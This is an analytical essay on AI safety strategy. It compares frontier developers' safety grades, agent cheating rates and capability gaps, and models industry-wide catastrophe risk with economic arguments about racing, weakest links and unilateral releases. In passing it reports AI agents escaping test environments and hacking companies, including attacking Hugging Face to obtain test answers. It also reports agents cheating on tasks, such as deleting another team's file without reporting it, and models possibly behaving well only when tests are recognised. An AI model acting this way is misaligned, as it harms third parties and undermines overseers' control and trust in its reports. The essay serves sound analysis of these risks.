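The companies' scores are closest on existential safety, the domain that covers plans and research for keeping control of systems at least as capable as people. Anthropic and OpenAI have a D+, Google DeepMind has a D, and the other six have an F. The best and worst scores are 1.3 points apart, compared with 2.3 to 3.0 points in each of the other domains. Much of the overall ranking therefore comes from differences in openness, governance and present-day harms.

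Some of the index's indicators, such as watermarks, user privacy and military contracts, have little to do with losing control of an AI system. Averaging only risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety leaves the top four in the same order but moves xAI from seventh place to fifth, with about 0.6, against 0.2 for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud and zero for DeepSeek and Mistral. Judging alignment risk from the index therefore requires the domain scores as well as the overall letter grade.

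Companies' grades can also change quickly. Eight of the nine companies were in the previous edition, from December 2025. Since then, four have dropped to a lower grade, three have kept theirs and only Meta has improved. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in about seven months. An analyst who treats a developer's caution as fixed could therefore soon be wrong.

### Policies and conduct

The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and that its method may undervalue safety culture because it relies on publicly documented practices. It often cannot tell whether a company has a poor plan or has not published a good one. For example, it could not assess how much companies spend protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

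The five companies that answered the survey took the first five places, and the four that did not took the last four. Careful companies may be more willing to answer a survey about safety, but answering also gave the reviewers extra evidence and was itself one of the 37 indicators. Z.ai, which answered, and Alibaba Cloud, which did not, finished 0.01 points apart.

A lack of published evidence is especially hard to interpret for Chinese companies. The index was developed in an American and European setting, where companies regulate themselves and publish documents about it, whereas Chinese companies work under more binding rules. The institute gave its reviewers a guide to those rules so that they would not mistake a different system for carelessness. The reviewers still concluded that the marks of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies'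 own initiative. On whistleblowing, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there.

Where the reviewers did have evidence of a company's conduct, the conduct was often worse than the policy. They found this for whistleblowing at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. Meta's written policy was reasonable, for instance, but the company was enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. OpenAI disclosed that its own staff had been using a model widely for some time before outside testers finished their work. A misaligned model could do harm during that time. OpenAI's leaders can also overrule its safety advisory group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

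Events after June showed that models from all four of the highest-graded companies had broken into real systems during tests. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that on 16 July the model-sharing platform Hugging Face announced that an autonomous cyberattack had hit its systems, and that days later OpenAI revealed its own models were responsible. Anthropic's models also got out of internal tests and broke into companies' systems. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026) described similar cases.

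This shows that a company can earn a C+ and still fail to keep a model inside its test environment. It does not show that those four are less careful than xAI or DeepSeek, because a weaker model is less able to break into anything, a company that runs fewer tests has fewer accidents during tests, and a secretive company may never report one. Some people who know these companies well are also unhappy with them. After a resignation at Anthropic drew public attention in September, *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) reported researchers' view that the leading companies were too focused on racing while safety fell behind.

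### How their models behave

Another way to compare developers is to test the models they sell, which does not depend on what a company writes about itself. Two new sets of tests appeared on 1 December 2026. One, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, is an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index measures both because a model that refused everything would otherwise get the top score. Refusing harmful requests counts for more in the total. The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, and for now leaves out matters of judgment such as bias and manipulation.

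Artificial Analysis tests a closed model through the developer's own service, including any filters the developer runs around it, but tests an open-weight model without such filters. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so a person with bad intentions could leave the filters out. The comparison is therefore a fair measure of what such a person could get from each model, but a less fair measure of how carefully two companies trained their models. Because the test concerns harmful requests from users, a model could do very well on it and still be misaligned.

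The other new source, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, is more relevant to alignment. It includes a test of how often AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, cheat on ordinary work. Gray Swan, an AI safety and security start-up, writes its own tests and keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. Cheating here means taking a shortcut that earns credit without doing the job properly, or doing something off limits. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

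InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes a test of how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most, but two closed models cheated even more.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
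|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The worst of these models cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best, a far larger difference than any in the letter grades. Cheating is probably related to more serious failures, since research that Anthropic published in August found that models which learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in worse ways.

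But cheating rates also vary widely within a company. Google DeepMind's three models range from 8.0 percent, near the lowest in the table, to 62.8 percent, the highest. Its two Gemini 4 models cheated much less than the older Gemini 3.8 Flash, which suggests that a developer can reduce cheating a great deal from one generation to the next. OpenAI's record suggests the same. In July its agents attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and four months later one of its models had the lowest rate in the table. Alternatively, newer models may have become better at behaving well in situations that look like tests. The rates alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

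### Who is ahead, and by how much

There is almost no gap between the top developers. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, and its newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from the previous best of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead equals about four months of progress. The lead lasted roughly a week, until Epoch AI reported on 17 November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

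Open-weight models trail the best closed models by months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, from December 2026, AI researcher and writer Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a larger gap in cybersecurity in October, when the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The two estimates use different tests and models, so they don't show that the gap halved between October and December.

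Both figures measure how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now. A strategist usually wants to know how long a follower would take to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. The lag and the catch-up time are equal only if the follower matches the leader's past pace. It might go faster, because it can copy published methods and learn from the leader's products, or slower, because it has fewer chips. A follower that relies heavily on copying would also slow down once the leader had nothing new to copy. The AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up is therefore compatible with a measured gap of three months.

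The measured gap also depends on what companies release, and governments now sometimes delay releases. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that OpenAI at first gave GPT-5.6 only to selected partners because the US government had asked for time to assess it. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models. Such restrictions keep a leader's public score lower while its research continues, so followers can appear to be catching up when they are not.

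Because of such rapid change, the safety index no longer covers all the developers that matter. Moonshot made the best Chinese open-weight model in Raschka's comparison and Amazon made the best American one, but neither is among the index's nine companies. An analyst who needs a safety grade for the closest open-weight competitor has no grade to use, only the poor results of Moonshot's models in Gray Swan's test.

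### Where the money comes from

Anthropic depends on selling AI for its income. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and that it made an operating loss of $567 million. It had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic can pay these bills only if sales keep growing quickly or investors keep lending.

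OpenAI is in a similar position. Benjamin Todd estimated in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that the two companies together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July. OpenAI has also been preparing to sell shares to the public, which would make it answerable to many more investors. According to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), it postponed the sale in September, when its chief executive and Anthropic's both called for slower development.

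A company like this would improve its finances by pausing new training runs for a few months, as long as its customers stayed, because it would spend less while still earning income from sales. The danger is that customers would move to a competitor with a better model, which could happen quickly when two companies are tied and new models arrive every few weeks.

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising and could survive a year of poor AI sales far more easily than Anthropic. Alphabet still has a reason to hurry, because people who ask a chatbot a question may not use Google's search engine, where it sells many of its advertisements. Meta also earns most of its money from advertising and could be just as patient, yet it scored 1.32 on the safety index, below Google DeepMind's 2.01. Other income may make it easier for a company to be cautious, but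 it is evidently not enough to ensure caution.

xAI has been part of SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, since February 2026. Its owner can pay for AI out of other business, and Elon Musk, who runs both, has been open about wanting to catch up. International Business Times UK quoted him in November as calling the forthcoming Grok 4.8 "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and as predicting that Grok 5 would overtake it within two or three months. A developer that is behind, has a wealthy owner and aims to take the lead has less to lose by hurrying than one with an established business to protect.

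The Chinese developers that release their models' weights give up much of the chance to charge for each use, since anyone can run the models. They can afford this for different reasons. Alibaba can sell customers the computing power to run its models, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that pays for its research. Z.ai, which is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, depends more directly on selling AI services. None of them can recall downloaded copies if a flaw turns up later, whereas a developer with a closed model can withdraw it.

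### Are the most capable developers the most careful?

On the available measures, the most capable developers at the end of 2026 are mostly also the most careful. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models and the three highest grades on the safety index. If care and capability were unrelated, two rankings of nine companies would have the same top three only about once in 84 times. In Gray Swan's test, Anthropic and OpenAI tied for the most capable model, and their agents cheated least. Google is an exception in that test, with one model that did worse than Grok.

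The index makes the connection look somewhat stronger than it is, because large, rich companies can pay for safety research, outside testing and staff who write long reports, all of which raise their scores. A small company could score badly on most indicators without being reckless. The connection is also weaker among companies below the top of the index. xAI, an American company with closed models, scores close to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its weights.

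The effect of jurisdiction is even harder to separate from the other factors. The top four companies on the index are American or American-owned and keep their models closed, but they are also rich and have worked on AI for a long time. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, would not guess whether the top three did well because of their country or because of their money and experience. Nine companies are too few to settle the question. The three that failed are from the United States, China and France, so a country's strict or lax rules do not determine a company's result by themselves.

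Developers a few months behind the leaders tend to be less careful, which matters for alignment strategy. If this pattern continues, each dangerous level of capability will first appear at a company that tests its models fairly thoroughly, and then within months at others that test much less thoroughly. Magma, the imagined company that leads and worries about careless competitors, is a reasonable description of the leading developers but a poor one of those further behind, which have no lead to give up for precautions.

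The leaders' greater care may not last, because they have made some of it depend on their competitors. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence gathering for the index, told Krishan that Anthropic once promised to pause on its own if its models passed certain thresholds without adequate safeguards. It now promises only to consider a pause if competitors do the same. OpenAI added similar conditions to its commitments, and Google DeepMind and Meta dropped their pledges to pause alone. How carefully Anthropic behaves at a dangerous moment could therefore depend on what xAI or DeepSeek is doing, and grading each company separately leaves that out.

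## Why average safety can misstate total risk

Suppose an analyst could measure each frontier developer's safety effort exactly. Safety effort means the resources a developer puts into making its systems safe, such as the share of its compute that goes to safety research. The easiest way to estimate the whole industry's risk from these measurements is to treat every developer as if it made the average effort. This gives the right answer if the developers' hazards add up and each hazard falls linearly as safety effort rises.

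Hazards add up when each developer's systems are a separate source of danger and a catastrophe at one developer is a catastrophe for all. Gan uses this rule in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, where a disaster at any lab destroys what every lab stood to gain. Suppose developer i makes an effort of s_i and has a cumulative hazard of a − b·s_i over some period. The total for N developers is

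H = N·a − b·(s_1 + … + s_N) = N × (a − b × average effort)

With a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, developers with efforts of 1, 2 and 3 have hazards of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.6. Three developers with an effort of 2 each have the same total. Moving effort from one developer to another doesn't change the total, just as moving income between Gorman's households didn't change their total spending. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45 percent, in both cases. Adding the three separate probabilities for the first group would give 54 percent, which is too high because it counts some futures more than once.

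### Diminishing returns

The straight line cannot continue forever, because in this example an effort of 4 would remove all the hazard and an effort of 5 would make it negative. More plausibly, a developer's first precautions reduce the hazard more than later ones do. In Gan's models, for example, safety knowledge S multiplies the hazard by e^(−S). A simple version gives each developer a cumulative hazard of e^(−s), so each extra unit of effort removes 63 percent of the remaining hazard.

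The developers with efforts of 1, 2 and 3 then have hazards of 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050. These add up to 0.553, which gives a 42.5 percent probability of catastrophe. Three developers with the average effort of 2 would have a total hazard of 0.406 and a 33.4 percent probability of catastrophe. Using the average effort understates the risk by 9 percentage points because the least careful developer's shortfall adds 0.233 to the total hazard, while the most careful developer's extra effort subtracts only 0.086.

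An analyst who knows how widely developers differ can correct most of this error. If the differences are not too large, the true total risk is about 1 + v/2 times the total calculated as if every developer were average, where v is the variance of their efforts. Here v is two thirds, so the correction raises the estimate from 0.406 to 0.541.

The same curve affects where extra effort does the most good. One more small unit removes about 7.4 times as much hazard at the least careful developer as at the most careful one. Larger changes also have very unequal effects, even when they raise average effort by the same amount:

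| Efforts | Average effort | Cumulative hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.553 | 42.5% |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0.406 | 33.4% |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2.33 | 0.522 | 40.6% |
| 2, 2, 3 | 2.33 | 0.320 | 27.4% |

Even if the most careful developer eliminated its own hazard, the probability would still be 39.5 percent. This is a problem for the hope that careful companies will start a "race to the top" by setting an example. *Don't Rely on a "Race to the Top"* points out that Anthropic often cites its safety framework as evidence that such a race can work, but that Meta published its own framework only 17 months later, and argues for also "lifting up the floor". The arithmetic supports this if a unit of effort is about equally hard to get from every developer, though it may be much harder to get from one that doesn't want to make it.

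All this assumes that effort protects only the developer that makes it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, made a different assumption. He modelled a society of N people who each spend x on safety, and gave the risk of extinction as

(1 − φ)·δ₀ + φ·δ₀·e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of it that spending can remove, and α is how effective the spending is. Spending has diminishing returns, and its effect depends only on the total, Nx, regardless of who spends it. For a 1 percent risk over ten years, half of it removable, Jones calculated that society should spend 15.8 percent of its income to reduce it.

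Jones's formula fits research that everyone can read and use, but not a company's testing and monitoring of its own models, which doesn't make a competitor's models safer. Developers do both kinds of work, so the error from using their average effort depends partly on how much of their work they share.

The exponential curve is also an assumption, which neither Gan nor Jones estimated from data. Some precautions may do little until they are nearly complete. Sealing a test environment, for example, may do little if one internet connection stays open. Suppose a developer's hazard stays at 0.3 until its effort reaches 2.5 and then drops to zero. Three developers with efforts of 1, 2 and 3 would have a total hazard of 0.6, but three developers at the average effort of 2 would have 0.9, so the average overstates the risk.

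### When the careful developers are also the most capable

A careless developer with a weak model may be less dangerous than a careful one with a very strong model. To allow for this, let c_i be a weight for developer i's capability and h_i its hazard per unit of weight, which is higher for careless developers. The total is then

H = Σ c_i·h_i = N × [average c × average h + Cov(c, h)]

The covariance, Cov(c, h), is the average of (c_i − average c) × (h_i − average h). It is positive if the more capable developers tend to be careless and negative if they tend to be careful. Multiplying average capability by average hazard leaves out the covariance.

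Suppose the developers with efforts of 1, 2 and 3 have capability weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so that the most careful is also the most capable. The covariance is −0.053, the total hazard falls from 0.553 to 0.394, and the probability of catastrophe is 32.6 percent. If the least careful developer is the most capable instead, the covariance is +0.053, the total hazard rises to 0.712, and the probability is 50.9 percent. Average effort and average capability are the same in both cases.

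The 32.6 percent is close to the 33.4 percent for three identical average developers because two errors almost cancel out. Using the average understates risk by leaving out diminishing returns and overstates it by leaving out the link between care and capability. An analyst could therefore get roughly the right total from a single-developer model and still be badly wrong about which developer to worry about.

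Real capability weights may be much more unequal than these. In Gan's calibration, three quarters of the hazard comes from the second half of the capability scale. A lab at full speed gets through that half in about three months, so when the leader finishes, an otherwise identical lab three months behind has built up only about a quarter as much hazard.

The covariance is probably negative at the end of 2026, since the companies with the strongest public models also have the highest safety grades. But a follower that keeps developing will later reach the leader's present level, and its capability weight may catch up over several years. The leaders' greater care then delays the followers' hazard without removing it, unless the leaders use the time to produce safety methods or defences that also work against the followers' systems. In one scenario from *Agreements Have a Clock*, the leading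 country's labs put only 2.5 percent of their compute into capability research while another country races to catch up. The overall probability of catastrophe in that scenario is 57 percent, and the follower accounts for 33 of those percentage points.

In some economic models, only the most capable firm contributes to the risk. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms and a steadily rising safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. The hazard is zero while both firms are below the threshold. Above it, the hazard depends only on how far the more capable firm has gone past it. If the threshold is at 10 and the firms are at 12 and 14, that distance is 4. The firm at 12 adds nothing to the hazard, although it is also past the threshold. Using the firms' average capability would give a distance of only 3.

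This rule suits dangers that come from being the first to build something unfamiliar, but it suits dangers from careless followers less well. Fudenberg and Koh use one threshold for both firms, so in their model a follower cannot lose control of a system that the leader has already learned to handle safely.

### The lowest dyke

Economists have studied similar questions about public goods, which people can enjoy without paying and without leaving less for others. National defence is the usual example. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that it may instead depend on the smallest contribution, which he called the weakest-link case, or on the largest, which he called the best-shot case. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) examined whether it helps to think of AI safety as a public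 good.

Jack Hirshleifer's weakest-link example was a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each resident builds a dyke on their own stretch of coast. Once the sea gets over the lowest dyke, it floods the whole island. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* gives real and imagined examples of each kind of public good. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link, since the disease could have spread again from its last natural case, in Somalia in 1977. Deflecting an asteroid would require only one country to succeed. Climate change depends on the sum of all countries' emissions.

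Controlling AI has elements of both of Hirshleifer's cases. Containment can depend on the worst developer, because a system that escapes from one company can spread through others' computers. A developer can endanger others before it releases anything, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) traced that attack to pre-release testing.

A published safety discovery is closer to the best-shot case, because only one developer has to make it. If the developer with an effort of 3 could publish everything it had learned, and the other two put all of it into practice, each of the three would have a hazard of 0.050, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 42.5 to 13.9 percent without any new research. That reduction is an upper limit, because much of a developer's effort goes into work on its own models that others cannot copy,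 and competitors may not adopt a method that slows them down or costs them money.

How contributions combine also affects how much people contribute. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian assumes that each person adds effort until another unit costs more than it is worth to them. If only the sum of efforts matters, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, and the same is true in the best-shot case. In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by doing more than the person with the lowest ratio, so everyone matches that person's effort.

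In an example based on Varian's result, three developers have benefit-cost ratios of about 2.7, 7.4 and 20, and the probability of failure is e^(−x), where x is effective effort. Acting alone, they would choose efforts of 1, 2 and 3. If x is the sum of their efforts, they choose 0, 0 and 3, and the probability of failure is 5 percent. If x is the smallest of their efforts, they all choose 1, and the probability is 37 percent. Average effort is 1 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which risk the industry faces.

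Adding people can also make a system less reliable. Varian found that this tends to happen when people's costs of effort differ and reliability depends on the weakest link, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with very high costs. If reliability instead depends on the sum of everyone's effort, adding people with differing costs tends to make the system more reliable. If everyone is identical, adding people makes no difference in either case.

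One advantage of weakest-link goods is that nobody can leave the work to others. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the least free riding in the weakest-link case and the most in the best-shot case. But people who match each other's effort can match at a low level. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their safety frameworks that they consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models.

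That comparison makes some sense for misuse. If a criminal can already get the same help from a competitor's model, strict safeguards on a second model prevent little harm. It makes much less sense for loss of control, because a second misaligned system is a new danger even if a competitor's system is already misaligned.

### One release among ten developers

For some decisions, one developer's mistake is enough to cause harm. Once a company has published a model's weights, for example, other companies cannot reverse that by keeping their own models private. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that situations where any one party can act alone cause problems even when everyone involved wants what is best for the world.

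In their model, N people can each take some action that affects everyone. Its true value to the world is V, but each person sees only an estimate of V with a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If V is negative, the probability that one person wrongly acts is p = 1 − F(−V), where F(d) is the probability that an error is no larger than d. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one person acts is

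P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose ten developers, none of them selfish or biased towards release, each have an independent 5 percent chance of deciding on a harmful release. The probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent, because the most optimistic of the ten decides for everyone. If the errors in their estimates are normally distributed, the average of the ten estimates would favour release in only about one in ten million cases.

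The same 5 percent average can correspond to different overall risks. If one developer had a 50 percent chance of making the harmful release and the other nine had none, the overall probability would be 50 percent. If all ten relied on the same flawed test and always made the same mistake together, that probability would be only 5 percent. An analyst therefore needs to know how much developers' risks differ and whether they are likely to be wrong at the same time.

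The same arithmetic applies when any one party can block a good action, as permanent members of the UN Security Council can with their vetoes. If a worthwhile safety agreement needs all ten developers to sign, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing, the agreement has about a 40 percent chance of failing.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggested several remedies. People can share their evidence before they decide, or each can demand a larger margin of benefit. In one example, a person acting alone should go ahead whenever the estimated benefit is above zero, but two people should each wait for an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations of the error, and four should each wait for at least 1. People can also decide by vote. If ten developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, a majority would favour the harmful release about three times in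 a million. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety rules, which they did at the Asilomar conference the following February.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people wrongly treat the unilateralist's curse as a flaw in all collective action. Someone who understands the situation can correct for it, as the higher thresholds show. This is a fair point about careful, public-spirited people, but it is less reassuring about companies, which may profit from a release and may not know how many others are considering the same one.

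Another objection is that acting alone often turns out well. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites Bostrom and colleagues’ concession that history does not clearly favour conformity. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues answered that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. Neither side has counted cases systematically. The historical examples are also weak evidence about AI if a single wrong release could do permanent damage that later successes could not make up for.

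### Only as safe as the least safe developer?

People sometimes sum up the weakest-link argument by saying that AI is only as safe as its least safe developer. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, used a version of this in the subtitle of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". FAR.AI was writing about misuse, where the slogan is close to the truth because a person whom one model refuses to help will probably try others.

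Looking only at the least safe developer understates the total risk, because the others can also lose control of their systems. If three equally capable developers have hazards of 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, the least safe one alone has a 31 percent probability of causing a catastrophe, but the probability across all three is 42.5 percent.

Average safety can also draw attention to the wrong company. If the least careful developer is so far behind that its capability weight is 0.1, its hazard falls to 0.037, below the 0.050 of the most careful developer, whose weight is still 1. A regulator that spent all its time on the least careful developer would then miss most of the danger. This applies only when that developer is far behind, and the three-month gap between the best closed and open-weight models in late 2026 may not be enough.

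The slogan also fails when others can defend themselves. In Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, a careful resident of Anarchia builds a dyke around their own land. The imaginary island is a square divided equally between two people, each with a coastline twice as long as one side of the square. The careful resident can stay dry whatever the neighbour does by also building along the border, which makes the dyke half as long again. If both want protection, this costs more than cooperation, because together they need four sides of dyke, but they need five if the careful resident builds a complete ring and the neighbour then protects the remaining coast.

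The AI equivalent of a ring dyke might be a company or country using its own AI systems to find and repair security holes before a careless developer's system can exploit them. That could limit the damage from a system that needs to break into other people's computers. It would do less against a system that helped someone make a contagious disease, because protection would also require vaccines, hospitals and the cooperation of other countries.

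## What changes when there are several developers

Adding up developers' hazards gives the industry's risk at a given speed, but it does not explain why the industry moves at that speed. Each developer picks its own pace, and its best pace depends on how many competitors it has. Identical developers provide the cleanest test of the single-developer model, because if three copies of a lab behave differently from the same lab on its own, the difference must come from their number.

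Li Gan runs this test in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, with N identical labs going through the takeoff period. Each lab has its own chips and models, and chooses a fixed share of its compute to spend on capability research. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers.

A lab that reaches the end of the period has a business worth B, and one of the labs also wins a prize worth Π, which stands for commercial leadership. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all of this, so each lab tries to maximise

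chance that no lab has a catastrophe × discount for waiting × (B + Π × its own chance of winning)

Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. Each month of head start multiplies the lab's odds against any one rival by e^κ. With Gan's κ of 0.075, a year's head start multiplies those odds by about 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals therefore wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time with no head start.

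### What a month of delay has to be worth

Slowing down gives safety research more time. Let V be the fall in cumulative hazard if all the labs slow down enough to arrive one month later. The labs will accept the delay only if V is large enough to make up for what they lose. Gan calls this minimum value of V the hurdle.

If one rule sets the same research share for every lab, they all finish together, so a month's delay doesn't change any lab's chance of winning. The only cost is that the labs get their money a month later, which lowers its value by 0.25 percent at a discount rate r of 3 percent a year. Together, they should accept any month of delay that lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025.

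Without a common rule, each lab works out the costs and benefits for itself. Suppose one of N level labs slows down alone and arrives a month later. It still loses r by waiting. It also becomes less likely to win the prize. Its chance was 1/N, and falling a month behind lowers that by about κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). Multiplying by Π and dividing by what the lab expected to earn, B + Π/N, gives a loss of

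κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB)

Here π is the prize's share of everything the labs could gain. In return, the hazard falls by only V/N, because the other labs' systems are as dangerous as before. The lab accepts the month if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle for a racing lab:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three labs and a prize worth half the total, the hurdle is 8.25 percent a month, 33 times as high as under a common rule. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of that. Another 0.5 points, or (N − 1)r, arise because one lab's delay makes all three businesses safer but the lab counts only the benefit to its own. The remaining 7.5 points come from the prize.

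If N is 1, both of the larger parts disappear and the hurdle is r. A lone developer therefore chooses the same pace as an industry under a common rule. An analyst who asks how fast one company should go, ignoring all others, has unintentionally assumed perfect coordination. The answer may be good advice for three labs acting together, but none of them would follow it alone.

Some single-developer models avoid this mistake by fixing the speed of development in advance. Ajeya Cotra assumed that companies race, and Gan's paper on one lab's compute includes a deadline in its model. These assumptions restore the effect of competition, but analysts can no longer use the model to study what would slow the industry down, because its speed is an input.

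### From one lab to five

Gan's main results are:

| Case | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

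Going from three labs to two lowers the probability by 22 percentage points, not much less than the 28 points from a common rule with a 12-month limit on delay. With four or more labs, research stops growing only because there is no compute left to take from customers.

The whole increase from 53 to 81 percent comes from labs moving faster. Gan gives each lab 1/N of the hazard, so at any given pace the industry is equally dangerous however many labs it has. He also tried keeping each lab's hazard fixed, so that each new lab adds to the total. The prize then affects each lab most when there are three labs, and slightly less beyond that, because a lab with many rivals gains less from a small head start. Labs may slow down a little as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case from one lab to five.

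The race is bad for the labs themselves. By Gan's formula, each lab's expected payoff is about 3.3 times as large under the common rule as in the three-lab race. Every lab would therefore vote for the rule, but each would also want to break it, because a lab that secretly arrives a month ahead of the common-rule pace gains 2.75 percent of its expected payoff and loses about 0.08 percent through the added hazard.

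In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the whole AI industry to slow down. Parekh (2026) noted in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers, had publicly opposed the idea two days earlier. Executives can agree in public without giving anything up, so this is only weak evidence that their companies would accept a binding rule.

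They also can't simply write one themselves. Companies that agree to hold back their products may break competition law, and Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. Anthropic took only one of his three steps on its own, giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The other two were limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries and coordination with authoritarian governments.

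### How far to trust the numbers

As in Gan's other papers, the 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs. Gan then chose κ so that three labs would put 50 percent of their compute into capability research. His model therefore shows how strong the incentive must be if three labs race, but it can't be evidence that they would. At that pace, a month's delay removes 8.3 percent of the hazard. Impatience and indifference to the other labs would justify refusing a month's delay only if it removed less than 0.75 percent, so the prize has to explain the rest of the incentive.

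Nobody has measured κ, and it matters as much as the number of labs. If a head start were half as decisive, three labs would put 8 percent of compute into research, take 29 months and face a 49 percent chance of catastrophe. If it were twice as decisive, they would go as fast as they could. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because adding a lab raises the hurdle for any positive κ and any positive prize, as long as the industry's hazard at a given pace stays the same.

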